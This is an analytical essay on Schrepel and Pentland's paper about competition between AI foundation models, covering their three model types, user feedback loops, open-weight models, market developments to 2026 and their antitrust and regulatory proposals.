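# Schrepel and Pentland on competition between AI foundation models

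## The paper and its three types of foundation model

*Competition Between AI Foundation Models* (2023) is a working paper on whether a few firms will dominate the market for foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its authors are Thibault Schrepel, a competition lawyer at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They saw lively competition in mid-2023 but doubted that it would last by itself. A provider that gains users can learn from them, improve its model and attract more, which can leave the market dominated by a few firms that aren't especially innovative. Schrepel and Pentland think this feedback is strong for models open to everyone, weaker for models that serve one industry and weakest for models that serve a single user. They therefore want competition authorities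 to concentrate on the first group, and to protect rivals' access to users more than their access to data.

Schrepel and Pentland both brought older interests to the question. Schrepel describes himself as an "Arthurian", after W. Brian Arthur, the economist who coined the term "complexity economics". Arthur holds that people and firms keep reacting to patterns that their own actions have created, so an economy never quite settles. Schrepel (2024), in *The evolution of economies, technologies, and other institutions*, applies this idea to law, arguing that if markets keep changing, rules should adjust as their effects become known. One of his examples, a speed limit that changes with traffic and weather, comes from Pentland and the legal scholar Robert Mahari. In 2019, Pentland and Thomas Hardjono wrote about data cooperatives, bodies through which people pool their personal data and manage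 it together. The 2023 paper lists these cooperatives as a source of training data for models that a group shares.

Schrepel and Pentland dated the working paper 28 June 2023 and posted it on the preprint server SSRN on 10 July. The Network Law Review also ran a short summary they wrote to introduce it. The journal *Industrial and Corporate Change* published a revised version online in 2024 and in print in 2025 (Schrepel and Pentland 2025, volume 34, issue 5, pages 1085–1103). The abstract is the same in both versions. The journal's full text is available only to subscribers, so the account here relies on the June 2023 text and on Schrepel's later summary in the Network Law Review, *A Framework for Assessing the Competitiveness of AI Partnerships* (Winter 2025). In that summary, Schrepel judges partnerships between AI companies and large technology firms by whether they improve the model,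 and does not discuss the three types.

### The economics behind the argument

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. One kind is the large language model, which learns from large amounts of text how words and parts of words relate to one another. The usual way to adapt a foundation model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on narrower data, such as a law firm's documents, or on feedback from users.

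The paper's central economic idea is increasing returns, in which being ahead helps a product get further ahead. The opposite is diminishing returns, which the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* page explains with Norwegian hydropower. Norway has a limited number of good sites, and once producers have used them, hydropower gets more expensive and ends up sharing the market with petroleum. The QWERTY keyboard layout is an example of increasing returns. According to IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, each person who adopts it gives new typists and typewriter manufacturers another reason to do the same.

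Economists had long known that such markets existed. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if several firms all had increasing returns, the market would go to whichever got a good start, but according to the Santa Fe Institute page, this left open which firm that would be. In the 1980s, Arthur treated the contest as a random process with several possible endings. Small early events, such as an unexpected order, can decide between them, and the winning product need not be the best.

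Schrepel recounts that Arthur needed six years to get his main paper on increasing returns published, and that the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser objected that if Arthur was right, capitalism couldn't work. Later, both sides in the American antitrust case against Microsoft used the theory, which may explain why a firm dominates but doesn't show that it did anything wrong. A plaintiff can argue that an inferior product may become locked in, and a defendant can reply that in such a market somebody was always going to end up with most of the customers.

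Schrepel's 2025 summary defines increasing returns differently, as when "a marginal investment generates output above the average". This definition and Arthur's can give different results. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a chatbot's first million users raise its quality by ten points and the second million raise it by four. The average gain is seven points per million users, so the second million fell below it and returns are diminishing by the 2025 definition. They may still be increasing by Arthur's if the extra four points attract the next users before a rival can get them. The 2023 paper's argument depends on Arthur's definition, because the paper concedes that the ten-millionth user teaches a provider less than the first did.

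Where returns increase in this way, firms tend to compete *for* the market. People want to be on the social network their friends use, so either Facebook or Myspace was likely to end up with nearly everybody. Supermarkets, by contrast, compete *in* a market and divide its customers between them. Schrepel and Pentland write that foundation models "appear" to compete for the market, and they introduce the three types to show how far this is true.

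A competition authority is a public agency that enforces competition (antitrust) law, such as the European Commission or the US Federal Trade Commission. It can study a market before it suspects any particular firm. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, opened a review of foundation models in May 2023, according to its *AI Foundation Models technical update report*. An authority can also examine mergers and investigate conduct, such as a contract that forbids a customer to deal with rivals. Depending on the country, the authority or a court can then impose fines or remedies, which are orders meant to restore competition. Being large is generally not an offence in itself. Timing matters a good deal under increasing returns. Schrepel concludes from Arthur's work that early intervention can be light, while late intervention needs remedies strong enough to start the feedback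 for a firm other than the leader.

### The market in mid-2023

Schrepel and Pentland described a market that has since changed. ChatGPT had reportedly reached 100 million users in two months, and Google offered a chatbot called Bard. By the paper's figures, venture capital investment in generative AI startups had risen from $408 million in 2018 to $4.5 billion in 2022. Meta had recently released the weights of its LLaMA model, which are the numbers a computer needs to run it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, kept a public leaderboard with dozens of entries.

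Schrepel and Pentland thought the foundation model market looked unlike the early years of web search and social media because it had open alternatives from the start. They did not assume that these would last. The main question for them was whether open projects could keep improving or a few private companies would take over. The field has become more crowded since. In a 2026 report, the OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active text-to-text models rose from 22 to 453. However, the paper's argument depends on users, and these counts don't show which developers have them.

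The paper's terms are likely to confuse present-day readers. Schrepel and Pentland call a model "open access" when a company offers it through a programming interface (API) but keeps the model and the training data to itself. Their example is OpenAI. Most writers now call such models closed. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, classes OpenAI's GPT-4 as "limited access" and reserves "fully closed" for models that only the developer can use. The paper also cites a six-step scale of openness by the researcher Irene Solaiman, on which API access is the fourth step, below downloadable models and fully open ones. The paper uses "open source" loosely too, applying it to LLaMA because Meta released the weights. Such models are now more often called "open-weight".

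The labels matter because the paper goes on to propose antitrust exemptions for "open source and open access companies", a group that includes OpenAI by the paper's own example. Schrepel has since worked on a finer measure. *Measuring the openness of AI foundation models* (2025), which he wrote with Jason Potts, rates models by their licences. Schrepel explains in *A New Measure For GenAI Competition* that a licence determines who may use a model, on what conditions, and how much of the code, weights and training data reaches other developers. Rating licences places models on a spectrum instead of in the two broad classes of 2023.

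### Three types, sorted by access

Schrepel and Pentland criticize policymakers for treating all foundation models as one type and designing a single rule for them. They instead classify models first by who can use them.

| Type | Who can use it | Typical data | The paper's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Any internet user | Large and varied, or specific to a domain | ChatGPT and Bard; GitHub Copilot and BloombergGPT for single domains |
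| Ecosystem | A particular group | The group's private data, usually on top of a general public model | A model that companies in one industry train on their combined data |
| Personal | One person, company or government | That user's private data, on top of large-scale pre-training | BloombergGPT again; Microsoft products that combine OpenAI's models with a customer's data |

There are two kinds of general public model. The first handles all sorts of tasks, from business decisions to recipes, and Schrepel and Pentland compare its place among foundation models to that of Google Search among search engines. The second keeps to one domain, which can be a subject such as finance, a type of work such as programming, or a background process such as routing phone calls.

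An ecosystem model depends on data that isn't on the internet. Members of the group can contribute existing data, such as financial records or the minutes of meetings, or collect new data for the purpose. Companies in the same industry might use the model to learn how firms typically behave in a given situation. Schrepel and Pentland warn in a footnote that competitors that put their business secrets into one database may end up coordinating their conduct, which competition law forbids.

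Schrepel and Pentland also claim that ecosystem models are less likely to hallucinate (make things up) because developers train them on smaller datasets for fewer uses. Fewer uses do make a model easier to test thoroughly, so that part is convincing. The point about smaller datasets is hard to reconcile with the paper's account, in which most ecosystem models begin as general public models and so retain what they learned from much larger datasets.

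Personal models, the third type, were slow to attract users as standalone products. The term "personal" is broader than it sounds, since the single user may be a government.

### Cases that strain the scheme

The paper classes GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, as a general public model. That works if "any internet user" includes anyone willing to sign up for a programming tool, but Copilot is an application rather than a model. The Network Law Review has also published a description of generative AI in three layers: computing power and data, the foundation models that developers build with them, and the applications through which people use the models. Copilot and ChatGPT both belong to the application layer. The paper is really sorting services by access, and one model can underlie services of all three types. If a company connects Copilot to its private code for its own staff,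 the service becomes personal by the paper's test because it has a single customer and draws on that customer's data, even though the underlying model may be the same one everyone else uses.

The classification of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, is harder to defend. Schrepel and Pentland first present it as a general public model for a single domain, then two pages later list it among the "private initiatives" under personal models. It can't be both under the access test. If only Bloomberg uses the model, it is personal, since a company can be the one user. If Bloomberg's clients can use it as well, it is an ecosystem model. It would be a general public model only if Bloomberg opened it to everyone. Schrepel and Pentland probably classified it by subject matter in the first passage and by ownership in the second. The inconsistency matters somewhat because the strength of the feedback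 and the attention they want from authorities both depend on the type of model.

The line between ecosystem and personal models is also odd. A bank with 100,000 employees counts as one user, while five small firms that share a model form an ecosystem. That line may suit privacy law or contracts, but it fits less well with an argument about learning from users, since the bank's staff will produce far more feedback than the five firms.

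Personalised AI agents are a more pressing case that has come up since 2023. Küsters and Kullas call them the next frontier of competition in a 2026 assessment of the generative AI market for the think tank cep. An agent might run on a widely available general model and handle one person's email and calendar. Only that person can use the agent, with its memory and its connections to their accounts, so it is personal by the access test, even though anyone can use the underlying model. The provider also doesn't need to fine-tune a model on the person's data, as the paper expects for a personal model. It can give the general model the relevant messages each time the person asks for something.

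A personal agent built on a general public model fits two types at once. This complicates the paper's forecast that personal models will have low barriers to entry and intense competition. A startup may well find it easy to build the personal layer, but unless it runs an open-weight model itself, it has to buy access to the underlying model from a general public provider, in the market where Schrepel and Pentland expect a few firms to dominate. If that provider also sells a personal agent, the startup has to buy from a competitor.

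## How design, user feedback and openness affect concentration

Schrepel and Pentland think two things determine how concentrated the market for foundation models becomes. The first is design, meaning what goes into a model before its release, mainly data and money. A clearly inferior model won't last long enough to gain many users. The second is how quickly the provider gains users and learns from them after release.

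### Data and money

Schrepel and Pentland argue that the sheer amount of data matters less and less. To show how datasets had grown, they write that OpenAI's GPT-2 was "trained on 1.5 billion parameters" and GPT-3 on 175 billion. This confuses parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, with data, the text from which the model learns. The figures show that OpenAI's models grew more than a hundredfold, but not how much text they learned from. The paper's other evidence for diminishing returns is also about model size. It is a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the era of giant models was ending.

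Correcting the error may even weaken the argument. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj interpret a study by Google's DeepMind as showing that model size and training data can broadly substitute for each other. If so, a developer that stops building bigger models may need more data.

Schrepel and Pentland's remaining evidence is a list of recent techniques, several of which save computing power rather than data. Microsoft's LoRA cuts the number of parameters a developer has to adjust in fine-tuning. A DeepMind method lets a small model match much larger ones by looking things up as it writes, but the database it uses contains trillions of words and word parts. Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, did get good results from a small, high-quality dataset, but its developers started from LLaMA, which Meta had already trained on a large one. The list supports the claim that adapting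 a model takes little data, but not that a newcomer can build one from scratch without a lot of it.

The argument about unique data doesn't depend on the error, and it has held up better. Google can keep rivals away from YouTube's transcripts and comments and train on them itself. Schrepel and Pentland expect this to help its models with all questions about culture, not just those about videos. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) warned that developers would soon run out of high-quality public text, and reported that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers. By then Google and Meta were training on data from their own platforms, and Elon Musk's xAI on posts from X.

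The paper reaches no conclusion on costs. Its figures from 2023 and earlier include a reported $20 million for Google to train its PaLM model and $700,000 a day for OpenAI to run ChatGPT. At that rate, running ChatGPT for a month cost about as much as training PaLM. The paper also states that OpenAI spent $540 million developing GPT-4 in 2022, although the headline of the article it cites gives that sum as the company's loss. However, Nvidia claimed that its chips could cut the cost of training a language model from $10 million to $400,000.

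It kept getting cheaper to use a model of a given quality and more expensive to stay at the frontier. Quality-adjusted prices for using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for the most advanced systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years.

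### From more users to a stronger position

Schrepel and Pentland describe four ways in which users strengthen the provider of a general public model. The provider can improve the model by learning from what people type. It can afford to license data from sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, which had begun to charge for access in 2023. Its reputation attracts partners, as with ChatGPT and Microsoft's search engine Bing. Its revenue pays for advertising, which brings in more users. A company that already has billions of users can avoid much of that expense by adding a model to its existing products.

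Schrepel and Pentland use "learning curve" to mean only the relation between the number of users and the provider's ability to improve the model by learning from them. They cite the economist Hal Varian, who insisted that this is learning by doing, not a network effect. Each new subscriber to a telephone network directly benefits the others, whereas ChatGPT's users gain little directly when someone else joins, as Korinek and Vipra also note. The difference matters because a rival can't buy a network of users but may be able to buy lessons about its model from somebody else.

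Each additional user's feedback improves a model less as the number of users grows, but the financial and distribution benefits of growth needn't diminish in the same way. If a data licence costs every buyer the same, its cost per user keeps falling as the provider grows. A leader could therefore stay ahead long after user feedback had stopped improving its model much, provided that its users bring in more than it costs to answer their questions.

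The strength of the feedback differs between the three types of model, and so do the predictions:

| Type | Returns from more users | What limits them | Expected competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Strong | Later users teach less than early ones | Large providers dominate early; smaller ones may later match their quality |
| Ecosystem | Moderate | Lessons from one industry don't transfer well to another | More models survive, probably with one leader per use |
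| Personal | Small | Tuning for one user does little for the next | Lasting rivalry with fairly low barriers to entry |

A model that helps judges draft decisions is of no use to a sporting goods company planning its strategy, so dominance in one industry should not extend to others. In personal models, Schrepel and Pentland expect Apple to have an early advantage because of its reputation, and Google because of its reach. They think a much better product could still overtake both companies, because the fine-tuning for each user matters most.

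### When smaller rivals can catch up

Schrepel and Pentland infer the later catch-up in general models from the flattening learning curve. An invented example (not theirs) can illustrate why this needs a further assumption. Suppose a leader always has ten times as many users as its rival, and call the number of users *n*.

If quality equals log10(*n*), where *n* is the number of users, it rises by one point whenever *n* grows tenfold. The curve flattens a great deal, since going from 1 million to 10 million users adds one point and the next point takes another 90 million. If quality instead equals *n*/(*n* + 1 million), the curve also flattens, but quality can never exceed 1.

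| Leader's users | Rival's users | Gap with log10(*n*) | Gap with *n*/(*n* + 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 1 | 0.41 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 1 | 0.08 |

With the logarithm, the gap stays at 1 however large both firms grow. With the other formula, the leader pulls away and the rival then closes in, as the paper predicts. So if the ratio of users stays constant, the rival catches up only if there is a limit to what users can teach, or at least if the curve flattens faster than the logarithm. It isn't enough that later users teach less than earlier ones. Korinek and Vipra summarise a similar view from the economist Joshua Gans, that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to more data fall quickly enough.

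Meta has published unusually detailed evidence on whether there is a ceiling. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company kept retraining a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight more versions, using conversations with earlier ones as training data, and tested each for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users engaged.

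Recent conversations were especially useful. In one test, training on prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of older traffic raised engagement among active users by 10.6%. This is good evidence for the feedback loop, since rivals cannot access people's conversations with Meta's latest model.

But Meta had far more conversations than it could use, so it trained on a filtered sample. Once a provider has enough traffic to fill such a sample, additional users presumably add much less. User reactions were also noisy. Nie and colleagues took their main training signal from trained annotators who compared responses, and a smaller company can hire annotators too. The team optimized version 12 too heavily for the scores of a model trained on user traffic, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

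Engagement also isn't the same as quality. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics problems, while the Llama model Meta started from scored 68.0%. Meta finished version 7 before the public launch, so the loss came from tuning for conversation, not from the public's data. Nie and colleagues also didn't vary the number of users, so we can't estimate the slope of the learning curve from their results.

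Feedback can also be hard to use in a small service. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an assistant for Nvidia's own staff, which makes it a personal model in Schrepel and Pentland's terms. It had 800 weekly active users. Of 495 complaints, 26 came from questions the system had sent to the wrong specialist module and about 16 from questions it had reworded badly. The other 91.5% fitted neither category.

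### Open-weight models

Open-weight models provide another test of the feedback argument. When others run such a model themselves, its developer doesn't see the conversations. If learning from users were the main source of quality, open-weight models should keep falling further behind.

Open models have so far stayed within months of closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and found an average of four months for the period since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for some abilities, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 8–10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and at 4–6 months on public ones. Public benchmarks probably overstate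 open models' abilities, since developers can train towards them.

Open-weight models can lag closed ones by only a few months and still have a sizeable gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. It scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60.

Even the longer estimates are hard to reconcile with user feedback being the main source of quality. They don't rule out a smaller role for it, because open-weight developers have some access to users. Alibaba, for example, charges customers to run its Qwen models on its own cloud. Developers can also train on the answers of closed models, and so gain some of the improvements that came from user feedback on those models.

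Open models have a price advantage. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. His comparison needs some caution because he counts Meta's Muse Spark as open, although Meta didn't publish its weights.

Open models' share of use is less clear. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open model that caused a stir when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025. They think newer open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models in August 2026. That count reflects how much developers adapt the models, but it doesn't measure how many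 people use the results.

A licence can also restrict who benefits from a published model. Meta's licence for Llama excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, so that rival social networks couldn't use it. Because of restrictions like this, Schrepel and Jason Potts rate licences in *Measuring the openness of AI foundation models*. They applied their measure to GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and models from Mistral and Midjourney, and their results differed considerably from existing rankings. Schrepel expects open licences to help competing developers as well as the businesses that build on a model. He thinks openness by itself resolves most antitrust concerns, because outsiders can inspect an open model and develop their own version of it.

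Azoulay and colleagues disagree, and call debates about the true meaning of openness a distraction. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominated synthetic insulin more than two decades after their formulation patents expired, because they kept their brands and distribution. By the end of 2023, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were derived from Meta's leaked Llama, but customers still adopted closed models. Azoulay and colleagues had Meta in mind when they hoped that a "rogue" technology giant would give models away for its own strategic reasons. Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, which shows that it could not be relied on to do this.

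In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally analyse why a developer might open or close its model. The developer sets a fee and a degree of openness, and a second company adapts the model for its own customers. By the time a rival developer enters, the second company has learned to adapt the first model more cheaply, and that experience is hard to carry over to the rival's model. The quality of the underlying model never changes in this account, so user growth can lock customers in without the improvement that Schrepel and Pentland describe.

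The developer's best choice depends on how much its customer learns:

- With little learning, it opens up fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave.
- With more learning, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness, because published tools and documentation would also make it easier to switch.
- With strong learning, it charges a low fee and can afford to be more open again, since the customer's experience is now enough to keep it.

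When learning is strong, a law requiring full openness could backfire. The developer might stop trying to keep the customer and raise its fee, and the customer would then put less work into adapting the model. Xu and colleagues find that this problem can disappear if experience carries over to other models. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* notes that empirical work on such trade-offs is scarce.

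### The predictions and the market of 2026

General models began with a dominant firm. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that at the end of 2023, ChatGPT had 39% of the generative AI market, Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, had another 30%, and Google had 7%. By November 2024, however, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. One was xAI, which reached third place on a leading user-rated ranking within 17 months of its founding. Its rise is hard to reconcile with the feedback argument and suggests that money could make up for a late start, although xAI also had close ties to X.

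The number of leading developers has since grown. The OECD counts eight that offer the best available performance for a given price, whereas three years earlier there were two. A developer rarely holds that position for more than a few months.

Fewer companies have large user bases than have high-quality models. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The monthly figure includes people who used the app only once that month, so OpenAI's lead is probably larger than the gap between these figures. Schrepel and Pentland predicted that a leader might keep its position after smaller rivals matched its quality, and something like this has happened with OpenAI. Gemini's growth also fits their point about distribution, since Google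 could promote it to its existing users.

Still, other explanations fit these facts at least as well. Korinek and Vipra argue that the fixed cost of training rises with each generation of models, so a market of a given size can support fewer developers unless demand grows just as fast. They accept that user data helps but say it is "not the main source of quality gains". They also describe a feedback loop that doesn't depend on users, in which a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner.

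Azoulay and colleagues look instead at the assets a developer needs to profit from a model: computing power, the capacity to serve users, safety work, benchmarks, private training data and user feedback. They expected large technology firms to control enough of these assets to keep newcomers out, but thought it was too early to tell whether feedback would favour large providers. The OECD, however, lists data feedback loops as a continuing risk, alongside high fixed costs and economies of scale. It also warns that falling prices may be misleading, because AI agents use so much more text per task that the total bill can rise.

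There is less evidence on the prediction that each industry use will have one leader, and that evidence looks unfavourable. Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic grew to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue largely on coding and agent tasks. It did so with general models. The coding tool Cursor combines models from several developers. Developers of general models have an advantage because they can spread training costs over many industries. The leader in an industry may therefore be an application that switches between general models.

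Personal agents partly fit the forecast. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, and that they competed with Meta's Muse and an agent from a startup called Instinct. So a newcomer could enter, but Meta's existing audience helped Muse greatly. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. Schrepel and Pentland expected such head starts to matter less in this market because one person's data does little to improve the service for another. But that data may make the person reluctant to leave if a new agent would have to learn their habits and contacts from scratch.

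## Recommendations to lawmakers

Regulation can help the largest providers if they are the only ones who can afford to comply. In June 2023, Schrepel and Pentland worried more about this than about having too few rules. They offered lawmakers a principle, "innovation first", and five proposals for putting it into practice.

### Innovation first

Under this principle, lawmakers and enforcers may restrict innovation only to address existing, documented risks. They should reject precaution, which means restricting a technology because of harm it might do later. Only fundamental rights can override the protection of innovation.

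These conditions aren't quite consistent. A documented wave of chatbot fraud would satisfy the first, but it isn't obviously a matter of fundamental rights. Schrepel and Pentland also write that innovation should have "reasonable priority", which is much weaker. They probably mean the weaker version, since they say they don't want to rule out all restrictions.

Schrepel and Pentland's case for the principle is mainly economic. They cite an OECD estimate that innovation often accounts for at least half of economic growth. They also think AI companies compete by displacing one another's products, so a rule that holds back newcomers removes the main pressure on the leaders. Some of the first calls for regulation came from large companies such as OpenAI, and Schrepel and Pentland suspected them of wanting to raise rivals' costs. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, similarly told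 the UK's competition authority that early intervention could stifle competition between models. But it was objecting to competition rules, so its argument has little bearing on safety.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, want regulators to set safety and quality standards for the most capable models before harm occurs, and perhaps to require licences. They expect high training costs to leave few companies at the frontier, so customers can't do much to punish a bad product. Developers also discover some abilities only after training. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-3 could write code although it hadn't been trained to. If much of an industry relies on one model, an undiscovered fault could bring the industry to a halt.

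Vipra and Korinek compare frontier developers to banks, which must hold capital against losses that haven't happened yet. Regulators could likewise make developers spend a certain proportion on safety research. Vipra and Korinek are also less confident than Schrepel and Pentland that more competition is better. Companies in a close race may neglect safety, while a dominant company can use its profits to build powerful models sooner and to lobby against regulation. Vipra and Korinek therefore want authorities to keep the market open to newcomers and regulate the leaders somewhat like public utilities.

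Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a documented risk. Suppose a laboratory test shows that a model can help a novice break into a hospital's computers, but nobody has yet used it to do so. If the test counts as documentation, "innovation first" permits a lot of safety regulation. Schrepel and Pentland don't define the term, but they reject precaution and tell policymakers to resist "AI doomsayers", so they seem to want evidence of actual harm. Waiting for that evidence is reasonable when harm starts small and can be put right, but it's bad policy when the first case could be a disaster. Schrepel and Pentland don't apply the principle strictly themselves, since they would make major providers keep automated audit trails before anyone had shown that those providers did harm.

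### Rules that small firms can afford

Schrepel and Pentland first propose that, before enacting a rule, lawmakers publish an assessment of whether it would lead to monopoly power. They also recommend putting the heavier duties on large companies, using thresholds like those in the EU's Digital Services Act.

Schrepel and Pentland cite three studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The first found that profits fell by an average of 8% at affected companies, and by almost twice as much at small ones. The second found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new apps then halved. The third found that digital markets became more concentrated. These findings are good reasons to expect privacy rules to favour large companies, but they don't show whether the gain in privacy was worth these effects.

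Schrepel and Pentland's main example is the technical documentation that the draft AI Act required for "high-risk" systems. They imagine a start-up with a handful of employees and assume it would assign at least two of them to write and update this documentation. In a team of five, that would be 40% of the staff, possibly for a product with few users. They also write that the documentation had to show that a system fits the EU's "values", but their footnote cites the draft's first page for this. Under the current wording of Article 11, companies must show that they meet the Act's specific requirements.

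EU law has since become easier on small companies. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council allowed them to provide the documentation on a simplified form. The regulation also postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to its preamble, late technical standards made the burden heavier than expected. In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026), ACT, a lobby group whose members had called the duties disproportionate for small companies, welcomed several of the changes.

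The AI Act sets a computing threshold above which general-purpose models face heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission has estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies develop them.

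Schrepel and Pentland were thinking of user numbers, which are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A very capable model has few users on its first day, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people run it. A threshold based on computing power avoids both problems, but it will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

Vipra and Korinek accept that compliance has large fixed costs, which big companies bear more easily. They would keep the standards anyway and leave antitrust authorities to deal with any extra concentration. Assessing monopoly power isn't enough to decide whether to keep the standards, because a rule may increase concentration and still prevent enough harm to be worth having.

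### A council instead of an AI regulator

Schrepel and Pentland want regulators with AI expertise to write the rules, but they oppose a new AI agency. They think companies can win one regulator over to their own interests more easily than several that work together. They instead propose an informal council of existing regulators. The UK has such a council, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the authorities for data protection, competition, communications and finance.

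The council would prevent contradictory rules. In Schrepel and Pentland's example, one law requires a "representative" database while another restricts the personal data that would help make it representative. But an informal council can't change either law, and the EU had to legislate to address a similar conflict. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to correct bias, and the 2026 amendments extended this to other AI systems and to organisations that use them.

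Those amendments also gave more power to a single body, the Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, it now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group. The Commission also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. This makes responsibility clearer, but it also makes it easier for companies to know whom to lobby if they want to influence the rules.

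### Antitrust exemptions for open developers

The third proposal would help open-source and open-access companies share development costs, technical knowledge and marketing networks. These companies could form joint ventures without notifying competition authorities and form alliances without risking cartel penalties. Schrepel and Pentland would also widen the EU's research exemption, which automatically allows companies to do certain research and development together.

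They object to the conditions of that exemption that the partners' combined market share may not exceed 25% and that at least three comparable research efforts must compete with theirs. The second condition comes from a draft. The Commission dropped it from the final regulation, which it adopted on 1 June 2023, four weeks before the date of the working paper. Bristows reported this in *The New EU R&D Block Exemption and Guidelines* (2023) and noted that the UK had kept a similar condition. Schrepel and Pentland's criticism of the second condition is therefore out of date for the EU but still applied to British law at the time.

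The European Commission kept the 25% limit in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), but the limit is less strict than the paper suggests. It doesn't apply to partners that aren't competitors. Competitors above it lose the automatic exemption, but their agreement may still be lawful if an individual assessment supports it. Schrepel and Pentland also want an exemption for small and medium-sized companies that pool data to train personal models. Most groups of such companies would probably have a combined market share under 25% already.

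A more serious problem is that the paper's definition of "open access" covers both OpenAI and Google, since they offer APIs to models they keep private. According to figures Korinek and Vipra cite, ChatGPT and Google together had 46% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023. If an authority defined the market the same way, the two companies would have been well above the limit, but under the proposal they could have developed models together with an automatic exemption.

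They could also have set up a joint venture without telling the Commission. According to Global Competition Review's *EU Merger control Overview*, the main test for notification is combined worldwide revenue above €5 billion, with at least two of the companies each earning more than €250 million in the EU. Google's revenue alone far exceeds the first figure. An authority might still investigate later, but Vipra and Korinek warn that this is often too late in digital markets because important intellectual property may already have changed hands.

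Schrepel and Pentland limit the exemption to speeding up research and development, so they presumably don't mean to legalise price-fixing. But research partners can also agree to hold back a product. Bristows quotes EU guidelines under which an agreement that serves mainly to delay a product's entry to the market can count as a cartel. A promise of no cartel penalties would weaken the protection against such agreements in a market that Schrepel and Pentland expect a few firms to dominate.

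Lawmakers could avoid most of this by limiting the exemption to open-weight models with permissive licences. The AI Act is closer to that approach. It relieves developers of some documentation duties if they publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. A model available only through an API doesn't qualify.

### Training on public data

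Schrepel and Pentland recommend letting developers train on publicly available data even if somebody owns it or it concerns identifiable people. They think a ban on unlicensed training would favour the leaders, because large companies can pay for licences that small ones can't afford. They make a similar argument about personal data, because small companies tend to have less of it.

The exception would remove large companies' advantage in paying for licences, but not their more important advantage of controlling data that rivals can't use. Google could train on everyone else's public data for free while still stopping rivals from using YouTube's transcripts. Publishers that could no longer sell licences would also have more reason to put their work behind a paywall, where the exception wouldn't apply.

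This recommendation also conflicts with "innovation first". Schrepel and Pentland say that fundamental rights take priority over innovation, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both personal data and intellectual property. They don't explain why these two rights should be exceptions. Vipra and Korinek see data protection as a way to limit concentration. If companies may use data only for the purpose they collected it for, a platform might need separate consent before training on its users' posts.

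No jurisdiction discussed here has adopted the whole proposal:

- EU copyright law allows commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder opts out. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the GDPR largely untouched, and a separate bill to amend it was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).
- American courts decide case by case whether training is "fair use" of copyrighted work. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta on the training itself, but one of them ruled that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use.
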